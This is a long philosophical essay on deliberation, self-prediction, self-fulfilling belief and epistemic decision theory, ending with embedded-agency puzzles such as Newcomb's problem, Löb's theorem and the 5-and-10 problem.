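Spohn and Levi both measured belief by betting. Suppose someone would pay up to £7 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and would sell the ticket at the same price. Her *fair betting rate* for rain is 7 divided by 10, or 0.7, which on this view is her probability of rain.

Suppose the woman prefers staying at home to the party by 4 points. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes. If she buys it and goes, she gains 5, which is more than the 4 she loses by going, so she should do both. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she should decline. The betting rate, the price divided by the prize, is two thirds in both cases. Spohn concluded that her willingness to bet on her own act depends on how much she would gain and not on the betting rate. She therefore has no fair betting rate for going, and if probabilities are betting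 rates, she has no probability for it either.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supposes instead that she does have such a rate, and argues that this leads to trouble:

1. She prefers to stay at home, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she stays.
2. She can now stay with or without the ticket, or go with or without it.
3. At any price below 10, her best option is to buy the ticket and stay. Even at 10, she loses nothing by doing so.
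4. So her fair betting rate for staying is 1. If that is her probability, she is certain that she will stay.
5. By the weak thesis, an option that she is certain she won't take is not one she is choosing between. So going to the party is no longer open to her.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the principles of rational choice never rule out anything that is open to her.

Levi rejected the supposition because he wanted principles by which people sometimes shouldn't do what they could do. He thought that assigning probabilities to her own options would be useless to a person, because she couldn't use them to work out expected values, which is what he thought probabilities were for. He did not claim that she would contradict herself by assigning them.

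### What the price measures

The critics mainly deny that a probability is always a betting rate. James M. Joyce objected in 2002 that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. Rabinowicz concedes that the woman has no betting rate for her options, but thinks this only shows that betting rates sometimes fail to measure belief. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so would keep him awake. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure, just as a ticket that pays the woman to stay at home changes the probability that she will.

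Rabinowicz also finds a gap in each argument. Spohn's argument requires her to be certain, once she has bought the first ticket, that she will go to the party. If she has doubts, she may decline the ticket for fear of ending up at home and 10 points worse off. She could be certain of going if she were certain of acting rationally, but then she would know what she was going to do, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz objects to Levi's fourth step because she may be willing to buy the ticket and stay without being willing to buy the ticket considered by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may want to pull out and accelerate, but if he isn't sure that he will pull out, he should not accelerate.

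Levi replied that such doubts don't arise in his example, because staying with the ticket is a single option under her control. He seems right about the example, but this makes his conclusion harder to defend. If she controls both the bet and the outcome, the price she would pay shows what she can bring about rather than what she expects.

Rabinowicz devised a bet that gives her no extra reason to stay or to go, because she agrees on a price for the ticket with no idea whether the other party will require her to buy it or sell it. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept only a price that matches her probability. He admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will do, so the bet would hardly work as a practical test.

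Hájek denies two more of Levi's assumptions. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence seldom rules out a lapse. Even if she is certain of that, she may not yet know which option is rational, because she is still deliberating to find out. Savage's ideal person would see the answer immediately, but he would have no need to deliberate.

The philosopher Huw Price defended the thesis differently, arguing that from her own point of view the woman has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek answers that she has more evidence than anyone else. She knows about the nine parties, and she may notice a slight inclination to go that nobody else can detect. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, goes further and argues that someone deliberating can create evidence about her own act that outweighs earlier correlations, so the woman's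 nine refusals may count for little once she has resolved to go.

Spohn argued more simply that a person chooses the option she likes best, however likely she is to choose it, so she has no use for the probability. Rabinowicz replies that the probability may save her time, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive option she is very unlikely to take. He also asks why she should give up a belief that does no harm. Before she began deliberating, she could agree with her sister about the 80 per cent, and beginning to deliberate gives her no evidence against it. Hájek adds that without a probability for her own choice, she would lack probabilities for other things. If she thinks her sister will be annoyed if and only if she herself stays at home, she can't have a probability for her sister's annoyance either.

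### A forecast is not a reason

Something close to the thesis may still be true. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies that Hájek overlooked its most plausible version, that a person who is deliberating can't rationally take predictions of her own choice into account. This seems to allow her to have such predictions. The woman may know that she usually stays at home, but it would be odd to list this among her reasons for staying.

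*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will walk, but he hasn't decided to. Deciding to walk would also give him a view of his future, but that view would rest on his reasons for walking rather than on evidence that he will.

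*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) concludes that the disagreement is often about words. The thesis holds if we define belief by betting, but fails if we trivially extend that definition. That seems fair for the party, where little depends on the answer. But in some choices a person's forecast of her own act helps determine which act is better, so she would lose something by ignoring it.

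### An appointment in Damascus

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes an old story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper retold in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he already knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which he writes weeks ahead by predicting where people will be. The man dies if the book names the city he is in, and otherwise he lives.

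Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man, death is worth 0, and making the journey subtracts 1. Let *p* be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. If Death predicts perfectly, the book always matches what the man does, so *p* is also his probability that the book says Aleppo.

> Go to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1 = 9 − 10*p*
>
> Stay in Damascus: 10*p*

These sums follow *causal decision theory*. The man can't change what is in the book, so he weighs the possible entries by how likely he now thinks they are, whichever act he is evaluating. Under *evidential decision theory*, he would weigh them by how likely they are given the act. Death is then certain to be in whichever city he chooses, so going to Aleppo is worth −1 and staying in Damascus is worth 0. An evidential theorist would therefore stay and save the cost of the camel.

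A causal theorist has more trouble. If *p* is 0.2, going is worth 7 and staying is worth 2, so he should go. But when he notices this, he becomes more likely to go, so the book is more likely to say Aleppo, and going looks worse. In the 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms began to treat deliberation as a process in which each estimate changes the next. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes this process as a feedback loop in which the probabilities of the acts affect the probabilities of the facts, which affect the values of the acts, which affect the probabilities of the acts.

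Skyrms required the deliberator to "seek the good", which means making an act more probable when it looks better than the result he currently expects on average. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives an example of such a rule, for acts with positive values:

new probability of an act = old probability × value of the act ÷ average value

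The average weighs the value of each act by its current probability. When *p* is 0.2, the average is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3, so the new *p* is 0.2 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 0.467. Repeating the calculation gives:

> *p* = 0.200: going 7.00, staying 2.00
>
> *p* = 0.467: going 4.33, staying 4.67
>
> *p* = 0.448: going 4.52, staying 4.48
>
> *p* = 0.450: going 4.50, staying 4.50

He settles at *p* = 0.45, where 9 − 10*p* equals 10*p* and both acts are worth 4.5. If the journey didn't lower the value of going, he would settle at 0.5. If he overreacted, he might never settle. For example, if he jumped from 0.2 to 0.7, staying would look better by 5 points, and he might jump straight back. Armendt notes that he will settle if he makes smaller adjustments as he goes on.

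Death is never wrong, so the man can be sure that he will die and end up with 0 or −1. The figure of 4.5 is therefore not a forecast of how he will fare. A causal theorist would say that the sums compare what the two acts would bring about, given what the man believes about the book. An evidential theorist would say that a man who knows he will die in either city should not pay for a camel.

### What the resting point permits

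Philosophers who accept the causal sums still disagree about what the man may do. Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that a rational person must be at the resting point when choosing. In his view, an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong probabilities, so the gradual adjustment is only a way for us to find the right ones. He also held that acting while *p* is 0.45 is a *mixed act*, as if the man had left the choice to a coin that comes up Aleppo 45 per cent of the time.

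Joyce reaches the same resting point through a rule about evidence. A person should act on his evaluations only when they take account of all the relevant evidence available to him, and the man's own inclinations are relevant evidence. When *p* is 0.2, he prefers going only because he thinks he probably won't go. At 0.45 he has no preference, so he learns nothing new by noticing what he prefers, and he may then go or stay. Joyce now treats the 0.45 as a measure of how strongly the man leans towards going rather than as a plain prediction, so the man can lean slightly towards staying while thinking that neither act is better.

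Armendt thinks causal decision theory works without either requirement. Under the theory, the right act at any moment is whichever is best according to the man's current beliefs. If the last caravan leaves while *p* is still 0.2, he should be on it. Joyce would agree that he may stop early if the downsides of further thought are too great, so the two differ mainly over thought that has no downsides. Armendt also suggests that anyone who sees his deliberation heading for a tie should just pick, a shortcut he believes all three of them can accept.

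Picking a city may not end the man's difficulty. If he picks Aleppo and sets off, he knows that he is going, so *p* is close to 1 and turning back looks far better than riding on. Once he has turned back, the same argument favours Aleppo again. Joyce's rule about evidence seems to make this worse, because his choice is also evidence, and he has it without any effort. Joyce and Armendt accept that he will have grounds for regret whichever city he picks, and they don't count this against his choice. That is reasonable if he can't reconsider, but in the story he has a night's ride in which to do so.

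### The assassin's trembling hand

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used a similar case to argue that causal decision theory recommends bad choices. In Joyce's version, a woman is aiming a gun at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10 to her, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −10 because he will have her tortured. Thirty per cent of people like her have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss, while people without it never do. The lesion also gives people the nerve to kill, so 70 per cent of those with it shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it.

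Before she considers what she is likely to do, she puts her chance of having the lesion at 30 per cent, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Egan thought shooting was plainly irrational, because most people who shoot (three quarters of them, in Joyce's version) have the lesion and miss.

Armendt replies that Egan stops the deliberation after one step for no reason. When the woman expects to shoot, she should think she probably has the lesion, and under causal decision theory she should then not shoot. But if she expects not to shoot, her chance of having the lesion falls to one in eight, and shooting is again the better choice. Her deliberation settles when she thinks her chance of having the lesion is 50 per cent, because both acts are then worth 0.

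Joyce shows that this does not determine how likely she is to shoot. If she treats her growing inclination as news about herself and still believes that three quarters of those who shoot have the lesion, her deliberation comes to rest at a 60 per cent chance of shooting. If she instead still believes that 70 per cent of people with the lesion shoot and 10 per cent of people without it do, it comes to rest at 40 per cent. Joyce leans towards the second answer but has no decisive argument for it. On his view, she may shoot or not in either case. But if acting from the resting point means performing a mixed act, as Arntzenius held, she would need to know which answer was right.

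## Beliefs that alter the facts, from 2007

Expecting to enjoy a party may make a person enjoy it more. If beliefs have effects like this, someone who judges everything by its results might want to choose her beliefs for their effects, whether or not they are accurate.

In September 2007 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody could do this rationally. His essay *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, on the website Read the Sequences, opens with a scene from George Orwell's *1984* in which a torturer destroys a photograph and then seems to forget both the photograph and the forgetting. Yudkowsky was attacking the idea of "second-order rationality", which means choosing when to be rational, so as to have whichever biases make one happiest. A driver who overrates her own skill, for example, will worry less than other drivers, but she may also not bother with a seat belt. Whether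 this is a good bargain depends on how likely she is to crash, and so on how well she really drives. The argument runs:

1. To choose a bias for its effects, a person has to know what its effects would be.
2. To know that, she has to see the relevant facts without the bias.
3. Once she has seen them, she can't go back to not seeing them.

She could keep the bias without looking into it, but Yudkowsky called that "willful stupidity" rather than a rational choice.

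The second step seems too strong, because people usually make choices based on probabilities. Suppose the driver values peace of mind at 5 points and avoiding a serious crash at 1,000. If overconfidence raises the chance of a crash by one in a thousand, she loses 1 point on average. She could learn about this added risk from a study of other drivers, without finding out how well she drives herself. But to apply the study to herself, she would have to count herself among its overconfident drivers, which would soon end her overconfidence.

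Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against choosing a false belief than against choosing not to know, because ignorance is easier than bias to maintain under this kind of reflection. A man whose father had an untreatable hereditary disease may know that his own chance of having it is one in two, and still decline to be tested. He knows roughly how each result would affect him, and he isn't wrong about anything, since his evidence supports a chance of one in two.

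### A bias that somebody else picks

The argument also assumes that the same person chooses the belief and holds it. Suppose a coach knows that his runner is slightly behind the pace she needs, and that she gives up when she hears this. He calls out lap times two seconds too fast. She has the useful belief while he keeps the accurate one, so nobody has to forget anything. The coach faces the same difficulty as the harbour master, because if the runner learns of his habit, she will add the two seconds back.

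The runner might even tell her coach before the season to say whatever will make her run fastest. She would then have chosen to be biased without knowing how, and the choice need not be stupid if the coach has good judgement. But unless she forgets the request, each time he calls out a figure she will remember that he would have said it whether or not it was true.

Outside *1984*, people sometimes let others settle their beliefs without such trouble. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, a 2022 blog post, discusses a device that the philosopher David Christensen imagined in 2000. An amateur fish enthusiast meets an expert at a party and switches on a machine that finds a point on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. If he then believes that emperor angelfish have blue stripes but doesn't remember learning it, he can infer that the belief probably came from the expert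 and is therefore probably true. Remembering the machine gives him reason to trust his new belief, unlike the runner's memory of the request, which undermines the belief it produced.

This suggests that someone can safely choose beliefs for their consequences if the consequence she wants is the truth. Philosophers have worked out what such choices would look like, and some are very strange.

### Scoring a belief

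*Epistemic decision theory* applies the methods of ordinary decision theory to choosing beliefs instead of acts, with the aim of maximising accuracy. It often goes with *veritism*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines veritism as the view that only true belief has final epistemic value and only false belief has final epistemic disvalue. For beliefs that come in degrees, accuracy takes the place of truth. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0 to 1.

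To score a credence, count a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and square the gap between that number and the credence. For several propositions, add up the squares:

total error = Σ (truth value of X − credence in X)²

Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain has a squared error of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The *Brier score*, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the average of these squared errors.

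Squaring the gap rewards people for keeping the credence they think right. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and wonders whether she would do better to be certain of it. Her expected errors are:

> Credence 0.7: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
>
> Credence 1: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

She should stay at 0.7. If the score were the plain gap between her credence and the truth value (1 or 0), her expected error would be 0.42 at 0.7 but only 0.3 at certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate. A measure is *strictly proper* if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to score better than any others.

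We can also use the squared error to criticise credences. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, his total error will be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, it would be 0.5. In 1998 Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a family of such attempts to derive rules for belief from the methods of decision theory.

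Some philosophers doubt the numbers assigned to epistemic value. In ordinary decision theory, numbers for value come from a person's preferences, such as what she would pay for a ticket. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015), in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning*, argue that people who treat epistemic value as distinct from anyone's preferences undermine their own claim to measure it.

Another problem is that these sums assume that the man's credence doesn't affect the weather. Savage's theory of choice needs a similar assumption, which *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) illustrates with an oven. A person saves gas by leaving the oven off, whether she is going to eat well or go hungry. If she ignored the oven's effect on her dinner, she would conclude that she should never turn it on.

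### A leap and ten hidden children

In 2013 Hilary Greaves, who later defended global consequentialism, published several cases in which a person's credences do affect the facts. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If that credence is *x*, his expected error is

*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*)

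> Credence 0: 0
>
> Credence 0.5: 0.25
>
> Credence 0.9: 0.09
>
> Credence 1: 0

Bob will be right whether he is certain that he will make it or certain that he will fall. He cannot decide what to believe by asking what the chances are, because any credence he adopts will match the chance that it produces.

In Greaves's more troublesome case, Emily is walking in a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Suppose her credence that each hidden child will come out equals that chance. If she fully believes what she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, so her credence about each will be off by a half. If she denies what she sees, all ten are sure to come out, and she can be certain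 that they will.

> Believe it (*q* = 1): 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5
>
> Deny it (*q* = 0): 1 + 10 × 0 = 1

In general her expected error is 1 + 3*q* − 1.5*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0. So by holding one flagrantly false belief, she gets ten true ones. With three hidden children, believing her eyes would give an expected error of only 0.75, so she should believe them, but with five or more, the false belief gives the lower expected error. Konek and Levinstein point out that this bribe works only on some measures of accuracy, though for any measure one can construct a bribe that works.

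Most people think that Emily should go on believing that there is a child in front of her. Greaves agreed, but thought that any plausible theory that puts accuracy first would imply that Emily should take the bribe.

In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013), Selim Berker drew the more general conclusion that the other standards for belief do not rest on epistemic value. Critics of utilitarianism often complain that it would permit a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Berker argued that deriving what we ought to believe from what is good leads to equally implausible trade-offs.

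The comparison with surgery is suggestive but incomplete, because Emily wrongs no one when she stops believing a proposition, unlike a surgeon who kills a patient. Nobody thinks a doctor irrational for reading one journal and letting her subscription to another lapse, though she gives up some truths for others. Emily's trade seems worse because she has to believe something against the evidence in front of her. This gives Berker's conclusion some support, since it suggests that evidence matters apart from the number of truths it leads to, but the support comes more from our reaction to the case than from the analogy.

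### The shopper and the detective

Konek and Levinstein think Emily's case mixes up two questions. One is what she should do if she cares only about accuracy, and the answer is to take the bribe. The other is what state of belief she should be in.

Konek and Levinstein explain the difference with an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record. Konek and Levinstein hold that we should judge actions by whether they make the world fit what we want, and beliefs by whether they fit the world. A detective who wrote "butter" and then slipped some into the man's basket would have an accurate record, but he would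 not have done his job well.

A state of belief fails their test if the person in it should think some other state more accurate, given the world as it is. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. All ten children are out on the grass with the first, and she knows it, so she should think that certainty about all eleven would have an error of 0, compared with her own error of 1. She fails the test even though some of the ten would probably have stayed indoors if she had tried to adopt this better state. If she instead believes what she sees, she passes, because each hidden child has an even chance of being outside and she should expect no other credences to be more accurate than hers. By this test, believing what she sees is rational and taking the bribe is not, even though the bribe would lower her error from 2.5 to 1.

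Konek and Levinstein accept this result. They compare the bribe to a man always buying his partner socks for her birthday and then slipping her a pill that makes her want them. His present would match her wishes every year, but most partners would prefer that he paid attention to what they wanted. They add that which act will produce the most accuracy is a practical question, even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Building a particle accelerator produces a lot of accurate beliefs, but someone who fails to build one has not reasoned badly.

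Joyce defends the pursuit of accuracy in a similar way, by treating credences as estimates of how the world is rather than as means of changing it. It is less clear whether the resulting theory is still consequentialist. Konek and Levinstein say it is, because what a person should believe depends entirely on which belief states are good. Carr (2019) concludes that accuracy supports the usual rules for belief only if the decision theory behind it is nonconsequentialist. If consequentialism means judging things by their results, Carr's label seems more natural, since the theory excludes all the effects of believing.

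### An Emily who forgets

The test depends on what the bribed Emily knows. Her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, but Konek and Levinstein stipulate that she knows the chance of this is 1, and they require her to use the known chance when she compares states. They admit that this requirement would give the wrong answer if she had also deceived herself about the chances. A thorough self-deceiver would do so, like the torturer in *1984* or Bennett's Credamites, who forget how they came by the beliefs they willed.

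They could reply that her evidence should lead her to prefer another state, which is also a way to fail their test. That seems right, but then she fails because of her evidence, and the appeal to accuracy adds less than it seemed to.

*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* argues that focusing on how Emily's belief alters the facts is a mistake. According to the paper, she would be irrational to believe that there was no child even if the children in the summerhouse took no notice of her, because her belief wouldn't fit what she was seeing. If she also believed that she had taken a drug that made her hallucinate children, her beliefs would fit together, but she would be certain of something false for which she had never had evidence.

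But Christensen's machine might do this too, transferring one of the expert's errors along with many truths about fish, and using it would still seem reasonable. The post suggests that the cases differ because some beliefs matter more than others. A false belief about angelfish does little harm, but much of our thinking depends on whether our senses are reliable, so ten truths about children don't make up for being wrong about that.

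This explains why Emily should refuse the bribe when there are ten children in the summerhouse, but perhaps not why she should refuse it however many there are. If an error about her senses counted 100 times as much as an error about one child, denying what she sees would add 100 points of error, and believing it would add a quarter of a point for each child in the summerhouse. With more than 400 children there, denial would again give the lower total. Anyone who thinks she should still refuse has to say either that the weight is unlimited or, with Berker, that adding up errors was the wrong method.

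### No belief that fits

Emily could at least find a state that she would not want to exchange. In another of Greaves's cases, Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. She can't hide what she feels, so if her credence that he will promote her is *x*, the chance that he will is 1 − *x*. If she is 90 per cent confident, her chance is 10 per cent, but if she realises this and becomes 10 per cent confident, her chance rises to 90. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, and Greaves agrees with Konek and Levinstein that she should have it. Her position is much like that of the man in Damascus, whose deliberation also settled at a point where his prediction of what he would do stopped undermining his choice.

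Konek and Levinstein then change the case so that the boss will certainly promote Alice if her credence that he will is below 0.5, and certainly won't if it is 0.5 or above. No credence fits the facts now, because below 0.5 she should be certain of the promotion, and at 0.5 or above she should be certain that she won't get it. They accept that she will be irrational whatever she believes, and blame this on the situation she is in.

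The philosopher Michael Caie used a similar case in 2013 to argue that a rational person's credences may break the laws of probability. Suppose we score both Alice's credence that she will get the promotion and her credence that she won't. If her credence that she will is 0.5, she doesn't get it, so being certain that she won't is perfectly accurate, even though the two credences then add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

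> 0.5 that she will, 0.5 that she won't: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5
>
> 0.5 that she will, 1 that she won't: 0.25 + 0 = 0.25

The second pair adds up to 1.5, which the laws of probability forbid, but no pair that adds up to 1 is as accurate. This raises a difficulty for Joyce's proof, which was supposed to show that such credences are never the most accurate. If the facts were fixed, credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate than the second pair whether or not Alice got the promotion. But if she lowered her credence to 0.25, the boss would promote her, and her total error would rise to 1.125.

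Konek and Levinstein can answer that Alice shouldn't exploit her boss's habits to score well. The second pair also fails their test, because someone who is sure that she won't get the promotion should have a credence of 0 that she will. This protects the laws of probability from Caie's argument, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to obey them here, since she fails the test either way.

### Deciding what will be true

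Bob has the opposite problem, because he is rational by Konek and Levinstein's test whatever his credence. He therefore can't work out what to believe about the leap from either his evidence or their theory.

For a simpler example of the same thing, suppose people can do magic if and only if they believe they can. A sceptic who waits for evidence will never see herself do magic, so her doubt will always be correct, but a believer will be correct too. The sceptic could have done magic all along, but she never will if she may believe only what the facts already support. She would have to decide to believe she can do it before she could know that it was true.

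In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) develops a theory of such cases. He calls a belief self-fulfilling if it is true because the person believes it. This excludes a good weather forecaster's beliefs, which may be true whenever she holds them, but only because she follows the evidence. It also excludes beliefs that only improve the odds, such as a tennis player's confidence that she will win. Bob's certainty that he will clear the chasm qualifies, as does a hungry child's belief that she will be fed, if it prompts a parent to feed her.

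Antill thinks we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. To show that this is neither wishful thinking nor believing for a reward, he contrasts rewards for having a belief with what he calls optimistic reasons, which show something good about *what is believed*. Suppose a billionaire will give a million dollars to anyone who believes they will be a millionaire. The advantages of being a millionaire are then an optimistic reason to believe it, and believing it makes it true. Antill argues that in such a case a person can come to know what will happen by deciding what will happen, just as someone can know they will go for a walk by deciding to go.

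This seems different from ordinary wishful thinking, since a gambler's hopes have no effect on the horse. But Antill also holds that not believing the better outcome is an *epistemic* failing, which is harder to accept. If Bob is certain that he will fall, his belief fits his evidence and would turn out to be true. If he wanted to get across, his mistake seems to be practical.

Bob cannot decide what to believe without first knowing how his confidence affects his chances. If confidence helps but never raises his chance above 60 per cent, making himself certain could lead him to jump a chasm that he should have walked round. So Yudkowsky was right that Bob needs an accurate view of what a belief will do before he adopts it. In the original case, though, Bob can have that accurate view and still adopt the belief, because once he sees that certainty would get him across, he has good reason to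 think the certainty would be justified.

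## Agents inside the world they reason about, from 2010

To choose well, Bob had to treat his own confidence as one of the facts about the jump. Most formal theories of choice do not allow for this. They describe someone who stands outside her situation and affects it only through the option she picks. Her thinking takes no time, nobody reacts to it, and she does not have to reason about it.

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing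 a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking he is part of the game.

### Paying for the choice, whatever the reasoning

Treating an agent as outside the world she reasons about does no harm as long as the results depend only on what she chooses. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) made this condition explicit by calling a problem *decision-determined* if the agent's choice is the only thing about her that affects the payoff. In such a problem, the payoff can depend on a prediction of her choice, but not on her reasons or her method of choosing.

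Yudkowsky needed the condition for an argument about Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take one or both of two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if a reliable predictor has foreseen that she will take only box B, and is empty otherwise. Evidential decision theorists take only box B. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and they usually leave with $1,000. Gibbard and Harper explained this by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky answered that the predictor ignores how people reason, so a man who takes only box B because B is his lucky letter also gets the million.

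Yudkowsky also constructed a problem that breaks the rule. A superintelligent being shows a mother two boxes, with $1,000 in box A and $2,000 in box B, and threatens to kill her daughter unless she chooses between them by alphabetical order. The being can read her thoughts, and if she takes box A because she has worked out that this will save her daughter, the girl still dies. A human would probably fail, because she can't stop herself from considering the consequences. A machine that could rewrite its own program might succeed by first adding an instruction to use alphabetical order this once.

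Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes it rational to choose alphabetically. The being favours one method, and anyone could invent another being that favours a different one. He would judge a method only by how it does on problems where everyone who makes the same choice gets the same outcome.

Few real decisions meet this condition exactly, because thinking can have effects besides those of the choice it leads to. The woman with the electricity bills loses points for spending an evening on arithmetic, whichever tariff she ends up with, and Alice's boss reacts to how confident she feels. Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention, so his offer meets the condition only if his machine in effect predicts whether she will drink the toxin.

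For problems that do meet it, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who knows what each choice leads to for anyone who makes it, and picks the best. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time, her sums are:

> Take both: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000
>
> Take only box B: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

The agent takes only box B, and no other method can systematically beat its method on decision-determined problems. Joyce had already replied for the causal theorist that someone who takes both boxes may well wish she were the kind of person for whom the predictor fills box B. But since she isn't, Joyce argued, $1,000 was the most she could get, and she was right to take it.

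Whoever is right about Newcomb's problem, Gloria starts with a list of what each choice leads to. An agent inside the world has to work out that list from facts that include its own program.

### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey first published as illustrated posts in 2018, shows that this can go badly wrong even in a choice between $5 and $10. It describes two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe pays the agent the amount it takes. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10, it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

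This looks safe, because anyone can see that the 10 pays more. But if the search goes on for long enough, the agent takes the 5. Let S be the statement:

> If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0.

The proof begins like this:

1. Suppose S is provable, and the proof is short enough for the search to reach.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that the 5 leads to more than the 10 does.
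3. Its program tells it to take the 5 when it finds such a proof, so it takes the 5.
4. The universe pays it 5, so the first half of S is true.
5. It doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
6. So if S is provable, S is true.

This shows only that S would be true if it were provable. The agent knows its own program, so it can follow the same six steps. It can then use a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So the agent proves S and takes the 5.

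Löb's theorem is counterintuitive. Its proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then S is true".

1. Suppose L is provable.
2. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
3. From L, together with the fact that L is provable, the system can prove S.
4. The agent has already shown that S is true if it is provable. So S is true.
5. This shows that if L is provable, S is true. But that is L itself, so the system has just proved L.
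6. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

Löb's theorem means that a consistent system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it's true" only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove this for "0 equals 1", for example, it could prove that 0 equals 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L about what it knows or believes. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

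S is true, and the proof contains no error. The agent takes the 5 and gets 5. Because it never takes the 10, every statement that begins "if it takes the 10" is true, including "if it takes the 10, it gets a million dollars." The second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, but the agent needed to know what *would* happen if it did. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious counterfactual*. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the proof is correct, and experience doesn't help either, since the agent never sees what it would get by taking the 10.

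An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can get stuck in a similar way. The probability that it gets 10 given that it takes the 10 is the probability of both, divided by the probability that it takes the 10. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, this is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used Löb's theorem to design programs that read each other's code and cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyzes a program that searches for proofs up to a certain length and cooperates if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays a copy of itself,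 "the copy cooperates" is true if it is provable within the limit. A version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length then shows that, for any large enough limit, both copies find the proof and cooperate. So a logic too weak for Löb's theorem would keep the agent from taking the 5, but it would also remove this basis for cooperation.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to make the agent defy any proof about its own choice. Before comparing the options, it looks for a proof that it won't take the 10, and if it finds one, it takes the 10. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent must be willing to defy such proofs to avoid spurious ones.

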